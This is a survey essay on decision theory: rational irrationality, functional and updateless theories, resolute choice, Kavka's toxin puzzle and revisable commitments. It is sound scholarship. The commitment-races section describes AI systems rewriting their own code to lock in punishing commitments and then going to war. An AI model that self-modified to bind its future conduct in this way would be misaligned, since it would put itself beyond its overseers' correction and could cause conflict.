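Meacham acknowledges that his theory also has strange results. Under the evidential version, an agent should leave a thousand dollars in a transparent box even when she can already see the million. The theory also implies that an alcoholic who enjoys the atmosphere of her local bar should go there even if she expects to give in and drink, because her best strategy is to go and not drink. This is a serious problem for an agent without a lock, which may have good reason to doubt that it will carry out its best strategy. Meacham accepts that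 standard theory may still be the best overall, but he counts Eve's expulsion against it.

### Rational irrationality

A defender of refusal can give up the Binding Principle and still hold that a disposition worth acquiring may lead to irrational acts, such as paying Omega.

The economist Thomas Schelling gave this idea its best-known examples in *The Strategy of Conflict*. "It may be perfectly rational to wish oneself not altogether rational," Schelling (1980) writes. Someone facing extortion might protect his money by drugging himself or by breaking the hand he uses to sign cheques. An old English law made it a serious crime to pay tribute to coastal pirates. Pirates have less reason to threaten people who dare not pay, though the law may look cruel to the victims.

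Parfit's story of the father and the robber, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), is based on Schelling's work. After taking a drug that makes him irrational, the father tells the robber that he loves his children and so asks him to kill them. Torture does not work either, because he asks for more. Parfit argues that it was rational to take the drug and that it would be irrational to take an antidote while the robber is in the house, although what the father does under the drug's influence is crazy. Parfit calls this rational irrationality.

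Gauthier objected that the father's crazy behaviour is useful, and therefore rational, because it convinces the robber that threats won't work. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, changes the story so that the robber sees the father drink the drug and knows what it does. When the father then burns manuscripts he wants to keep, he gains nothing.

In another of Parfit's examples, which involves no drug, two people who cannot deceive each other share a desert island. One has a bomb and has made himself always carry out his threats, which lets him enslave the other. The slave frees himself by becoming someone who always ignores threats. Then, in a lapse of memory, the bomb's owner threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. The former slave refuses, and they both die. Becoming someone who ignores threats was a good bet, but Parfit thinks it was irrational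 to refuse the coconut when the former slave knew that refusing would be disastrous for him and better for no one.

A reward can also make a false belief worth having, but even a large reward doesn't make the belief true. If a rich predictor paid millions to anyone who believed that Paris is in Ohio, it might be sensible to acquire that belief. Parfit imagines a demon that rewards people for believing that acts are rational only if the person performing them is called Bertie and wears a pink bow tie.

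These cases are only partly like Omega's. The predictor who pays for a belief about Paris does not care what the believer does, whereas Omega's reward depends on an act. Parfit describes the acts that result from a useful disposition as unwelcome side effects, and burning the manuscripts fits that description because the father could have scared off the robber without it. But an agent who would earn $10,000 from an infallible Omega after heads cannot keep the $100 after tails. Parfit could reply that paying may be irrational even if the agent's disposition makes it unavoidable. On his view, an agent could have acted otherwise, in the sense that matters, if nothing but its own desires and dispositions prevented it.

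### A theory that recommends its own replacement

Critics of causal decision theory object that it tells its followers to stop following it. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) develops this objection in support of a rival theory related to updateless decision theory. A functional agent considers what would happen if its decision procedure gave a different answer, and assumes that an accurate prediction of that procedure would change too.

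The paper adapts another of Parfit's stories. A traveller is dying in the desert, and a driver offers to take her to the city if she will pay $1,000 on arrival. The driver cannot enforce the deal but detects lies with 99 per cent accuracy. Death is as bad for the traveller as losing $1,000,000. If the driver is equally good at recognising payers and refusers, a traveller who would pay has an expected loss of 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990, while one who would refuse has an expected loss of $990,000. Causal and evidential agents see no reason to pay once they are safely in the city, so they cannot honestly promise to, and the driver will almost certainly leave them behind.

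Either agent would pay for a way to make its promise binding. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) calls this odd, because a rational agent should be able to ignore bad options rather than pay to remove them. A functional agent doesn't need a lock, because it acts as it would have wished to bind itself to act. It therefore pays the driver, even without advance warning.

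Decision theory is supposed to help agents get what they want. *Functional Decision Theory* argues that the correct theory should therefore endorse its own use, and that causal theory does not. Some causal theorists, including James Joyce, accept this and hold that it can be rational to be inconsistent over time. The paper asks whether these theorists would hide decision theory textbooks from people they love, in case those people learned the correct theory and did worse.

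Parfit answered a similar complaint in 1984, when discussing the theory that it is rational to do whatever is best for oneself. This theory might imply that everyone should believe a different one, which would make it what he calls self-effacing. But if people changed their beliefs and their lives went better, the original theory would have achieved its aim. This would not show that the replacement is correct. If the original theory is true, a replacement that contradicts it is false, and if the original is false, its implications about what to believe are not evidence for anything. So the fact that causal theory implies agents should turn themselves into payers does not prove that paying is rational.

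This answer works best for agents that have a chance to take the advice. It does not help a traveller who is already in the desert and cannot bind herself, or the program facing Retro Blackmail, which causal theory never advises to change. A defender of causal theory has to call these cases bad luck, which is the excuse Meacham rejects. But functional theory has an unsolved problem too. The agent must work out what would follow if a fixed procedure gave an answer that it does not give, which is like asking what would follow if a sum came out differently. The 2017 paper concedes that nobody has a satisfactory account of how to do this.

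An agent can also pay the driver and refuse Omega. The traveller who reaches the city is almost certainly alive because she is the kind of person who pays, whereas an agent that has seen tails has gained nothing from being a payer. Gauthier at first accepted that refusing the coconut was rational because becoming a threat-ignorer had been rational. He later held that people need not stand by a disposition once they know that acquiring it has made their lives go worse. By that standard, the traveller should pay the driver $1,000, and an agent that became a payer only for Omega's game should keep its $100 after tails.

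## The view that a rational agent keeps to the best plan without a lock

An agent that never locked itself into a policy may still pay Omega the $100 because it thinks paying is rational. It doesn't need a lock, since it already chooses what a lock would have made it choose. Updateless theorists defend this view about Omega. Philosophers who study plans and intentions have defended similar views about other cases since the 1980s, but their reasons for keeping to a plan do not always extend to paying Omega.

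### The updateless choice rule

Let P(w) be the prior probability of a possible world w, and let U(π, w) be the value of what happens in that world if the agent's policy is π. The value of the policy is

V(π) = Σ P(w) × U(π, w),

where the sum runs over all possible worlds. The agent finds the policy π* with the highest value. When it later observes x, it performs π\*(x), the act that this policy assigns to x.

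An updateful agent would instead replace P(w) with P(w | x) and then compare the acts open to it.

In Omega's game the two worlds are heads and tails, and paying has the higher expected value ($4,950 against $0), so π* is the policy of paying. When Omega reports tails, the agent looks up what π* prescribes after tails and pays the $100 without recalculating the expected values.

*Embedded Agency* states the rule as doing "whatever your earlier self would have committed to do", a line quoted in Elias Schmied's *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory*. The earlier self need not have thought about the matter, because the agent can work out the best policy when the choice arises. The rule therefore covers Nesov's story, where the agent first hears of the game after the coin has landed.

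Calculating U(π, w) requires an account of how Omega's prediction would vary with the policy, because what happens after heads depends on that prediction. Functional decision theory, which Levinstein and Soares (2020) present in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, treats the prediction as depending on the output of the agent's decision function. Meacham's cohesive theory can use either a causal or an evidential link between policy and prediction.

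### Resolute choice and rational plans

Suppose that, unlike in Nesov's story, the agent hears of the game a day before Omega makes its prediction, and somebody offers it a reliable lock for $1,000. A naive agent plans to pay, declines the lock and then refuses to pay after tails. Omega foresees this, so the agent gets nothing after heads either. A sophisticated agent foresees its own refusal and buys the lock, so its expected gain is $3,950. A resolute agent plans to pay and does so without buying the lock, so its expected gain is the full $4,950.

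Edward McClennen defended resolute choice in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). He rejected separability, the assumption that an agent partway through a plan should choose as if the remaining choices were a new problem. On McClennen's view, the agent's earlier resolution is part of its situation and can change what it is rational to do. A resolute agent carries on because it adopted the plan. It has reason to be that sort of agent because it gets more of what it wants than a sophisticated agent, which has to spend resources on locks or give up good plans.

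This reason applies only if the agent has already adopted a plan. If it first hears of Omega after the coin lands tails, it has no plan to keep. Schmied similarly objects that theories based on plans, rules or dispositions fail in situations that nobody considered when forming them.

David Gauthier also thought that plans could justify acts that would otherwise be mistakes. In *How can intentions make actions rational*, Joe Mintoff quotes him as saying that his life may go better if he can commit himself to an act, even though some other act would be better for him when the time comes. Gauthier thinks it rational to commit himself in this way and to limit his later deliberation accordingly.

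In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), Gauthier argues that an agent should carry on with a plan only if doing so leaves it better off than if it had never adopted the plan. An agent therefore need not carry out every plan that was worth adopting. If a plan passes this test, the agent should carry on even if dropping the plan now would be better still. The traveller rescued from the desert therefore pays the driver, while an agent facing Omega after tails drops its plan and keeps the $100. Omega foresees this and gives such an agent nothing after heads.

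Andreou, in *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, distinguishes two kinds of argument for keeping to a plan. On the first, it can be rational not to reconsider the plan. On the second, if a way of deliberating is beneficial, it is rational to act on it even when it requires an act the agent would rather not perform. Gauthier and the updateless theorists both argue in the second way, but they measure the benefit at different times. Gauthier's agent asks whether the plan has benefited it, given what it now knows, whereas an updateless agent asks whether the policy was a good bet under its prior.

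### The toxin puzzle

Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle is about whether an agent can plan to do something it knows it will have no reason to do. A billionaire will pay the agent a million dollars if, at midnight, it intends to drink a toxin the next afternoon. A brain scanner checks whether the agent has the intention.

Kavka (1983), in *The Toxin Puzzle*, rules out the usual ways of binding oneself. The contract forbids the hero from giving himself extra incentives to drink the toxin, such as arranging that, if he does not drink, a hitman will kill him or all his money will go to the political party he likes least. It also forbids hypnosis and deliberate forgetting. He cannot plan to form the intention tonight and drop it tomorrow, because someone with that plan does not intend to drink.

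Defenders of plans should find this puzzle easier than Omega's. There is no coin toss to lose, and anyone who intends to drink and then drinks ends up with a million dollars and a day of illness.

Kavka nevertheless thinks that his hero cannot form the intention, or can do so only with extreme difficulty. He holds that intentions are dispositions to act that rest on reasons for the act itself. If they were instead orders people give themselves, the hero could simply give the order at midnight. The million dollars gives him a strong reason to intend to drink, but he will have no reason to drink and a good reason not to. Kavka thinks reasons for acting limit what people can intend, just as evidence limits what they can believe. *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?* reports that many philosophers, though not all, share his view that an ordinary rational agent could not form the intention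 simply by deciding to.

By Gauthier's test, however, the agent should drink the toxin. If it drinks in the afternoon, it has the million and a day of illness, which is better than having neither, as it would have without its plan. Because it can foresee this at midnight, it can sincerely intend to drink. The agent in Kavka's puzzle would prefer the million without the illness, but no plan achieves that, because it cannot adopt a plan to intend to drink and then not drink.

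An updateless agent also drinks. At midnight it works out what it will do in the afternoon, and it can intend to drink only if it concludes that it will. It therefore gets the million if its policy is to drink, and nothing otherwise.

Critics of Gauthier deny that a good reason to form an intention is a reason to carry it out. Mele (1996), in *Rational Intentions and the Toxin Puzzle*, criticises Gauthier and McClennen on the connection between forming an intention and carrying it out. Levy (2009), in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, argues that it could be rational to intend to drink the toxin but irrational to drink it, as in Parfit's cases of rational irrationality. Levy does not think that forming an intention creates an obligation, which counts against treating an intention as a promise to oneself. Kavka had allowed that such a promise would help somebody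 who took pride in never releasing himself from one, but added that the person in his puzzle was not that strange.

Michael Bratman defends keeping to plans in general but would not drink the toxin. In his view, people with limited time and foresight need settled intentions, because they could not coordinate anything if they reopened every question whenever they had to act. In *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention* (1998), he suggests that someone tempted to drop a plan should ask how they will feel about it once the plan has run its course. A person who resolved to stop at one glass of wine should keep to the plan, because they will be glad the next morning that they stopped. A person who planned to drink the toxin should not go through with it, because the money will already be in the bank and they would later wish they had poured the toxin away. They can foresee this at midnight,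 so they cannot rationally intend to drink.

Bratman's test also counts against paying Omega. An agent that pays after the coin lands tails will later see the $100 as spent for nothing, unless it still values its policy by the probabilities it held before the flip.

### Spohn's argument that a causal agent can drink

Wolfgang Spohn had been a committed causal theorist since the 1970s, and he used to say that people who take both of Newcomb's boxes end up poor because the predictor rewards irrationality. He came to find this excuse "self-pitying". Spohn (2012) argues in *Reversing 30 years of discussion* that causal decision theory itself, properly applied, recommends drinking the toxin and leaving the smaller prize in Newcomb's problem.

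In Spohn's version the reward is $10,000. The usual causal model of the puzzle includes whether the agent drinks, how it feels afterwards, what the scanner reads and whether the agent gets the reward. Drinking affects only how the agent feels, so under this model the agent should not drink. Spohn objects that the model leaves out the decision, which is a state of mind with effects of its own. He uses the term "reflexive decision model" for a model that includes the agent's decisions as well as its acts.

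In such a model, the result depends on when the agent decides. If it decides at noon, the scan is already over and deciding to drink can only make it ill. If it decides before midnight, the decision causes both the scanner's reading that night and the drinking the next day. In that case, deciding to drink brings $10,000 and a few hours of sickness, and deciding not to brings neither. A causal agent therefore decides to drink, and at noon it drinks without reconsidering.

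Every cause in this model comes before its effects. The decision causes both the scan's reading and the later drinking, so the two remain correlated if one removes the decision from the model and keeps only the acts and events. Spohn draws this correlation as a "shadow arrow" from the drinking back to the scan, which makes it look like backward causation.

Spohn treats only some correlations this way. If a gene caused both a desire to smoke and lung cancer, and smoking were harmless, he would see no point in giving up smoking. If the desire caused the cancer, he would say that a rational person should not have the desire, and so should not smoke. He thinks the decision to drink the toxin is like that desire, because its direct effects matter as well as the act it leads to.

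The argument requires that the agent not decide again at noon, and in Spohn's model this refusal to reconsider serves as a lock. His definition gives each act exactly one decision. He grants that a woman may sincerely intend to marry and change her mind two weeks later. But he says she cannot foresee a second decision while making the first, because then the first would not be a decision. Kavka's hero does foresee that he could reconsider at noon and would have good reason to. Spohn has shown that drinking is rational for an agent that can settle the question at midnight, an ability Kavka doubted.

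The same reasoning would let a causal agent pay Omega if it decided before the prediction, because its decision would cause both the prediction and the payment. The reasoning is harder to apply to an agent that first hears of the game after tails. Spohn faces this difficulty in Newcomb's problem, where people usually only start deliberating when they are in front of the boxes. He suggests that a rational person has been committed all along to leaving the smaller prize and discovers this by deliberating, just as most people believe that no polar bears live in Africa without ever having considered it. He admits this may be the weak part of his account.

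In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz takes Spohn to be recommending that people bind themselves before they know what they will face. An agent bound this way may leave the smaller prize behind, but Schwarz would not call that a rational decision, because the agent is only executing a plan. He also doubts that binding makes people better off. In a game he calls Newcomb's Revenge, a demon fills the closed box only for people who would take both boxes in the original problem. Those people get $1,001,000, while the people who bound themselves get $1,000.

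### Plans that are rational to choose and plans that are rational to carry out

Schwarz has a more general reason to doubt that a good plan justifies each of its steps. In *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, he calls a plan rationally choosable if an agent able to choose a whole plan at once could rationally choose it, and rationally implementable if the agent could rationally choose each act in it when the time comes. Defenders of resolute choice want every choosable plan to be implementable.

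He gives an example in which the two differ, adapted from the philosopher Arif Ahmed. A predictor has put $100 in a closed box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the agent to take a second, empty box too. The agent may take one box, take both, or let a fair coin decide. The predictor foresees a decision to toss the coin but not how it lands. Before opening anything, the agent must also bet on whether the prediction was right. A bet that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. The amounts for the coin are averages.

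| Plan | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box, bet the prediction was right | $125 | −$75 |
| Take one box, bet it was wrong | $75 | $75 |
| Take two boxes, bet it was right | $25 | $25 |
| Take two boxes, bet it was wrong | $175 | −$25 |
| Toss the coin, bet it was right | $75 | −$25 |
| Toss the coin, bet it was wrong | $125 | $25 |

Suppose a causal agent can choose a whole plan. If it settles on taking one box, it becomes confident that the predictor expected this, so the plan worth $175 looks better. If it settles on taking two boxes, the plan worth $75 in both columns looks better. The only stable plan is to toss the coin and bet against the predictor, which is worth $75 on average.

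An agent that makes the choices one at a time does better. Whether it has taken one box or two, it will trust the predictor and bet that the prediction was right. Knowing this, it can stably decide to take one box and end up with $125. It could also stably decide to take two boxes and end up with $25, but under the version of causal theory that Schwarz prefers, it should choose the better stable option. The only choosable plan is therefore not implementable, and Schwarz concludes that an agent in this position should not use a lock even if it has one.

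An updateless agent scores each plan together with the prediction that the plan would produce, so it picks the plan in the top row and gets $125 whether or not it can bind itself. The lock harms only an agent that treats the prediction as fixed while it compares plans.

In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, Schwarz objects to plans on the general ground that an agent controls only its present choice and should treat its later choices like those of another person. Two prisoners who both defect would have done better if both had cooperated, but neither could have brought that about alone. Likewise, a plan can be the best one available without giving the agent at noon any reason to do its part. McClennen would reply that the agent at noon is not like another person to the agent at midnight, because it remembers the plan and has the same aims. This reply is stronger for the toxin than for Omega,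 because the agent in Kavka's story learns nothing overnight that it could not have foreseen. Schwarz's principles also cover only cases where no relevant news arrives between the choices, so an agent could satisfy them all and still refuse Omega after tails.

### Updateless theory as an account of commitment

Schmied suggests that the two sides are answering different questions. On this proposal, decision theory is about which choices are rational, and updateless theory is about how an agent should commit its future self to choices that may be irrational. Schmied calls the second subject commitment theory. It starts from a single "great commitment" to do from now on whatever it would have been good to have committed to. People can make this commitment without knowing exactly what it covers and work out the details later.

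The proposal is meant to make the theory's hardest cases easier to accept. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* quotes one by the philosopher William MacAskill, in which the last person in the universe must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn her slowly to death. The right box is empty and costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor simulated her and put the bomb in the left box only if it predicted that she would take the right one. It errs once in a trillion trillion cases. By the prior, a policy of taking the left box carries that tiny chance of burning, and a policy of taking the right box costs $100. Unless her death is worse to her than losing about $10²⁶, under functional decision theory she should take the left box, although she can see the bomb.

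Schmied does not ask anyone to call taking the left box rational. A person who had made the great commitment might take it out of loyalty to her past self, as people get up early because they told themselves to the night before. Whether anyone could be that loyal is a psychological question. One reader of Schmied's essay would give up a few hundred dollars to honour such a commitment but not burn to death for it, explaining, "I can't precommit that hard."

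The proposal does not preserve the updateless answer to Omega's demand. If only a commitment justifies payment, an agent that never made one has no reason to pay, but the updateless rule says that it should. Wei Dai, who first proposed updateless theory, did not want to concede the word "rational" either. He replied that one should rule out a more elegant theory, on which it is enough to be rational at all times, before accepting that one has to force one's future self to be irrational. Schmied regards the proposal as a way to begin the conversation and thinks a full defence of updateless theory needs claims about metaphysics, such as which possible worlds count as real.

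Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped develop functional decision theory, objected that the proposal changes what agents do. A causal agent that makes the great commitment becomes the "son of CDT", which still refuses predictors that examined it before the commitment. Schmied answered that this doesn't matter for humans, because nobody has been predicting them in enough detail. That seems right, but it doesn't help a program whose original code a blackmailer has obtained.

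The philosopher Kenny Easwaran thinks that causal theory identifies the rational act and functional theory the rational procedure for making decisions, and that Newcomb's problem shows that the rational procedure does not always produce the rational act. Moral philosophers draw a similar distinction between judging single acts by their consequences and judging rules by theirs. Yudkowsky rejected this description too. He said that a functional agent has a fixed procedure and does not choose among alternative procedures. Its decision determines what that procedure outputs wherever it is computed.

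Critics doubt that this idea is clear enough to use. *Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* describes two predictors that always fill Newcomb's boxes identically. One checks for a gene that correlates with taking both boxes, and the other simulates the agent and makes mistakes in the same cases. Yet a functional agent takes both boxes from the first predictor and one from the second. Functional theorists accept the difference because only the simulator computes the agent's decision. They then have to say how much an imperfect simulation would change if the agent's procedure gave another answer. The essay argues that if they rely on how well the simulation correlates with the procedure, they end up with an updateless version of evidential theory.

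*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) sets out a framework for agents that learn alongside other agents. These agents are uncertain about their own policies as well as their surroundings, and the framework does not rely on what would follow if a fixed procedure gave a different answer. An agent that knows others resemble it treats its own choice as evidence about theirs, and acts as if it were deciding which universe it lives in. This reproduces some of the reasoning behind functional decision theory, including the case for cooperating with similar agents. But it does not by itself justify paying Omega, since an evidential agent also treats its choices as evidence and still refuses to pay once it has seen the coin land tails.

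*When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) argues that any workable theory should handle ordinary, real problems, and that functional theory adds little in many of them. When only one relevant instance of a function exists, choosing its output is the same as choosing an act. If smoking is harmless and only shares a cause with a disease, a smoker should smoke under either theory. This holds even if the shared cause changes how people make decisions, because other people's decisions don't affect the smoker's health. Omega's game is different because Omega must have worked out what the agent would do, and after heads the agent's winnings depend on what Omega concluded.

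## The view that commitments should stay open to revision

An updateless agent follows the policy that was best according to its prior, but a bounded agent's prior covers only the possibilities it has thought of. Suppose an agent resolves to pay Omega and then hears of No-mega for the first time. No-mega is a predictor that rewards agents who would refuse to pay Omega. If No-mega is likely enough, resolving to pay was a bad bet. The agent can stick to its resolution anyway, or it can work out what it should have resolved and do that.

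Macé and colleagues call an agent closed-minded if it sticks to its resolution and open-minded if it reconsiders. They favour a limited open-mindedness. An open-minded agent still pays Omega after the coin lands tails. It revises its policy only after awareness growth, which means coming to think of a possibility it had not considered before.

Awareness growth is common in ordinary life. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson give the example of someone choosing a career, who may compare pay, hours, prestige and benefits but still overlook something important.

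An agent can also suspect that its list of possibilities is incomplete without knowing what is missing. If it were merely uncertain, and nobody was trying to predict it, it would lose nothing by committing to a complete plan, because the plan could include an instruction for every possible outcome. Piermont (2017), in *Introspective Unawareness and Observable Choice*, shows that an agent aware of its own unawareness is unwilling to commit even to a plan of this kind, since it cannot write an instruction for an event it cannot describe.

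### How an open-minded agent revises its policy

The procedure starts at what Macé and colleagues call time 0, when the agent begins to act updatelessly. The agent adopts the policy that is best according to its prior over the possibilities it is aware of, and does not reconsider when it observes something that its prior allowed for.

When the agent becomes aware of a new possibility, it asks what prior it should have had at time 0, given everything it can now conceive of. It rescores the policies using that prior, rules out any that conflict with what it has already done, and follows the best of the rest until its awareness grows again. The result resembles Meacham's cohesive theory with initial probabilities that can change.

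An agent that hears of No-mega would decide what probability it should have given, at time 0, to meeting No-mega instead of Omega. Paying is the better policy only if that probability is below about 0.33, so the agent still pays if it settles on 0.2 but switches to refusing if it settles on 0.4.

A closed-minded agent avoids this work, but if it discovers a rule that forbids an action its plan requires, the plan no longer specifies what to do.

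A closed-minded agent can also get stuck with a poor bargain. Suppose a stranger has $100 to divide and makes a single offer, and both parties get nothing if the agent rejects it. An agent afraid of getting nothing might commit itself to accepting any offer above $20. It might then learn of Yudkowsky's proposed policy of rejecting unfair offers just often enough to make them unprofitable. If the agent accepts a $21 offer with 60% probability, the stranger can expect 0.6 × $79 = $47.40, which is less than the $50 he would keep after an even split. But a closed-minded agent can't adopt this policy, and a stranger who knows of its commitment has no reason to offer more than $21.

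### Why the coin does not reopen the question

Before the toss, the agent gave tails a probability of one half, and its expected gain of $4,950 from paying already included the possible $100 loss. Seeing the coin land tails therefore gives it no reason to think its calculation was wrong. But if the agent had never thought of No-mega, the calculation was incomplete, even though the plan may have been the best it could have made at the time.

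Ordinary updating cannot add a possibility the agent left out, because it only moves probability among possibilities that already have some. If an agent is certain that either X or Y is true and then thinks of Z, updating would leave Z with a probability of zero whatever the agent observed, so the agent has to build a new prior.

In Nesov's original story, the agent had never considered the game before Omega reported tails, so an open-minded agent builds a prior that includes the game. In that prior the coin is still fair, so the agent pays.

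Much depends on how the agent chooses the new prior, which Macé and colleagues leave open. The agent could treat all the possibilities as equally likely, or give more weight to simple ones. A popular rule, reverse Bayesianism, keeps the ratios between the old probabilities fixed. If an agent thought rain twice as likely as sunshine and then thinks of snow, it should still think rain twice as likely as sunshine, but the rule does not determine how likely snow is.

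Some philosophers object that the new possibility may change the relative probabilities of the old ones. Suppose an agent thinks heads and tails equally likely, and then realises that the coin could have heads on both sides. If it gives that possibility a probability of 0.2, the probability of heads rises to 0.6 and the probability of tails falls to 0.4, so the two are no longer equally likely.

The agent may also have learned of the possibility from someone who wants to influence it. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) models a principal who does not know another party's costs and can become aware of cost levels she had not considered. She must give at least some of the new levels a positive probability. But she applies reverse Bayesianism only to levels she cannot rule out, because the other party may have had its own reasons for making her aware of them.

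### Chicken against a predictor

Macé and colleagues illustrate their proposal with Chicken, a game in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. In their version, one driver is a predictor that perfectly foresees the policy of the other driver, Alice, and moves first. Alice sees the predictor's move before making her own. Her payoffs are as follows.

| | Predictor swerves | Predictor dares |
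|---|---|---|
| Alice dares | 0 | −10 |
| Alice swerves | between −1 and 0 | −1 |

If the predictor dares, Alice would rather swerve and lose 1 than crash and lose 10. But if the predictor expects her to swerve, it will dare, and she will lose 1. If her policy is to dare regardless of what she sees, the predictor foresees this and swerves, and she gets 0. An updateless Alice therefore adopts this policy.

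This policy is riskier if some predictors are crazy, meaning they dare no matter what Alice's policy is. Such a predictor need not be irrational. It might enjoy crashing, or have committed to daring because of some idea of fairness Alice has never come across.

Let p be the prior probability that the predictor is crazy. If Alice always dares, she crashes into crazy predictors and gets −10, but gets 0 against normal ones, so her expected payoff is −10p. If she swerves whenever the predictor dares, both kinds will dare and she gets −1. Swerving is the better policy if p is above 1/10.

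Now suppose Alice has never thought of crazy predictors. She has settled on always daring and expects the predictor to swerve, but it dares. This makes her think of crazy predictors for the first time, and she has to decide what p should have been at the outset. If she has no reason to think either kind more common, she may settle on 1/2. Always daring is then worth −5, so she swerves.

She might instead consider how crazy predictors could come to exist, for example through an evolutionary process that favoured a taste for crashing, and conclude that p should have been 1/20. Always daring is then worth −0.5, which is better than −1, so she dares, even though she knows she is about to crash. A normal predictor would have foreseen her choice and swerved, so this one must be crazy. She is like an agent who hands over $100 after tails.

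Alice's decision after she sees the predictor dare depends on what kind of agent she is:

| | Prior should have been p = 1/20 | Prior should have been p = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Updateful | Swerves | Swerves |
| Updateless and closed-minded | Dares | Dares |
| Updateless and open-minded | Dares | Swerves |

### Commitment races

Alice has only her own policy to worry about, because the predictor responds to it. In Chicken, a driver who throws her steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. If both drivers can commit themselves, each wants to do so first. Daniel Kokotajlo described the danger of this race in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019).

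Kokotajlo discusses agents that choose only by the expected consequences of their acts and disregard how the situation came about. He calls them bullies because they threaten anyone they expect to give in, and cowards because they give in to credible threats unless they have a reputation to protect. The first of them to commit can largely control what the others do.

Each agent learns about the others at its own pace, and when it chooses, it gives way to the commitments it knows about by then. It can avoid giving way by committing before it has learned much about them, so an agent can be first without committing earlier in time.

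Racing to commit first can leave both drivers worse off. Suppose both have Alice's payoffs, and each believes that if she waits, the other will commit first and she will have to swerve and lose 1. If she throws out her wheel now, she wins unless the other driver is doing the same, which has probability q. Her expected payoff from committing now is therefore −10q, which is better than −1 whenever q is below 1/10. Two drivers who both estimate q at 5 per cent will both throw out their wheels and lose 10 each, when either could have limited her loss to 1 by waiting.

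Kokotajlo gives an example in which both sides mean only to defend themselves. Two AI systems think briefly about game theory and then rewrite themselves to punish bullies severely. One regards any demand above the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains, as bullying. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope to gain. Years later they meet, each counts the other's reasonable request as bullying, and they go to war because neither can back down.

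Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent agents may commit too early, because they would all gain if everyone learned more before committing, but each gains individually by committing earlier, when it knows less. Humans have some protection because they find it hard to bind themselves, whereas a program can alter its code. As a toddler, a friend of Kokotajlo's used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. Luckily for the family, she couldn't make herself do it. Kokotajlo himself once resolved to be updateless from then on, and was later glad that the resolution wasn't binding.

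*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a 2025 post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), argues that agents don't need to hurry to commit. An agent only has to commit before it looks at the other side's commitment, and it can think for as long as it likes before looking. Each side would then choose a moderate demand and a moderate punishment. If two agents each demand 51 per cent of a pie, for example, each could destroy part of the other's share in proportion to its own shortfall. Under the post's proposed rule, both would end up with 47 per cent, which is much better than all-out war.

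The post's author later found a flaw in this advice that may be fatal. An agent following the advice could gain by adding an exception, which is to give way to any opponent that locked itself in before it could have known of the exception. This doesn't encourage threats, because the exception covers only opponents that couldn't have known about it. But if careful agents reason this way, an opponent that locks itself in without thinking will win after all.

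One proposed remedy is a public registry in which every commitment stays provisional for a fixed period, say a minute. If both drivers register a commitment to dare, the later one may make hers depend on whether the earlier one withdraws, so she can still swerve in time. The registry works only if the drivers have no easier way to bind themselves, such as throwing the steering wheel out of the window.

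### Commitments that others cannot see

In a game of chicken, a driver who throws out her steering wheel also fails if the other driver doesn't see her do it. He drives as he would have anyway, and she can no longer swerve. An agent that rewrites its code where nobody can inspect it has the same problem. Omega is unusual because it can see the agent's policy without being shown.

Even a small doubt about what the other side has seen might make a commitment useless. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, studied games in which a follower sees a slightly unreliable signal of the leader's move. If the follower is already certain what the leader will do, he dismisses any signal to the contrary as an error and responds the same way whatever he sees. The leader cannot influence him, so she simply chooses the best move for herself given his response. Bagwell concluded that the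 advantage of moving first disappears even if the signal is only slightly unreliable. In Chicken, a driver might throw her steering wheel out of the window to show that she cannot swerve, but if the other driver is already sure that she will swerve, he might dismiss what he saw as a mistake.

*Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (van Damme and Hurkens, 1997) argues that this conclusion holds only if the players never randomise. If they can randomise and errors in the signal are rare, there is always an equilibrium in which the leader does nearly as well as with a perfect signal. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player would gain by being the only one to change. *Perfect versus imperfect observability* reports an experiment with four versions of a game like Bagwell's, which differed in signal quality. Experienced players did not behave as Bagwell had predicted. A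 commitment can therefore still be useful when others see it imperfectly, as long as they take what they see seriously.

An open-minded commitment may be harder for an opponent to see than a closed-minded one. Besides knowing the agent's present policy, the opponent must work out what might occur to the agent later and how it would then revise its prior.

### What a revocable commitment gives away

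Critics of open-mindedness object that a commitment loses some of its value if the agent can revoke it. In Alice's game, for example, suppose she would put p at 1/2 as soon as she thought of crazy predictors. A normal predictor foresees that if it dares, she will think of them and swerve. So it dares, and she gets −1. If she were closed-minded, it would swerve and she would get 0. Macé and colleagues accept that the predictor is exploiting her open-mindedness.

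They reply that she is still following the best policy according to the prior she now endorses. If she had known about crazy predictors from the start and put p at 1/2, she would have planned to swerve, and normal predictors would have taken advantage of that too. Compared with swerving, daring would leave her 1 better off against a normal predictor and 9 worse off against a crazy one. With equal numbers of each, she would gain 0.5 and lose 4.5 on average.

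Macé and colleagues also consider a compromise in which the agent revises its policy unless doing so would let someone exploit it. Alice would then have to keep daring, although she now values that policy at −5. No rule can always both follow the best policy under the revised prior and prevent this kind of exploitation. Macé and colleagues prefer to follow the best policy and accept some exploitation.

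One critic argued that Alice should have allowed from the start that her picture of the game might be wrong, and that she could then have chosen a more cautious policy and kept to it. Defenders of open-mindedness agreed that she should set aside some probability for things she has not thought of, and that this would prevent some rash commitments. But setting aside that probability doesn't tell her what to do once she has thought of crazy predictors. She still has to decide whether to judge her policy by the old prior or by a better one.

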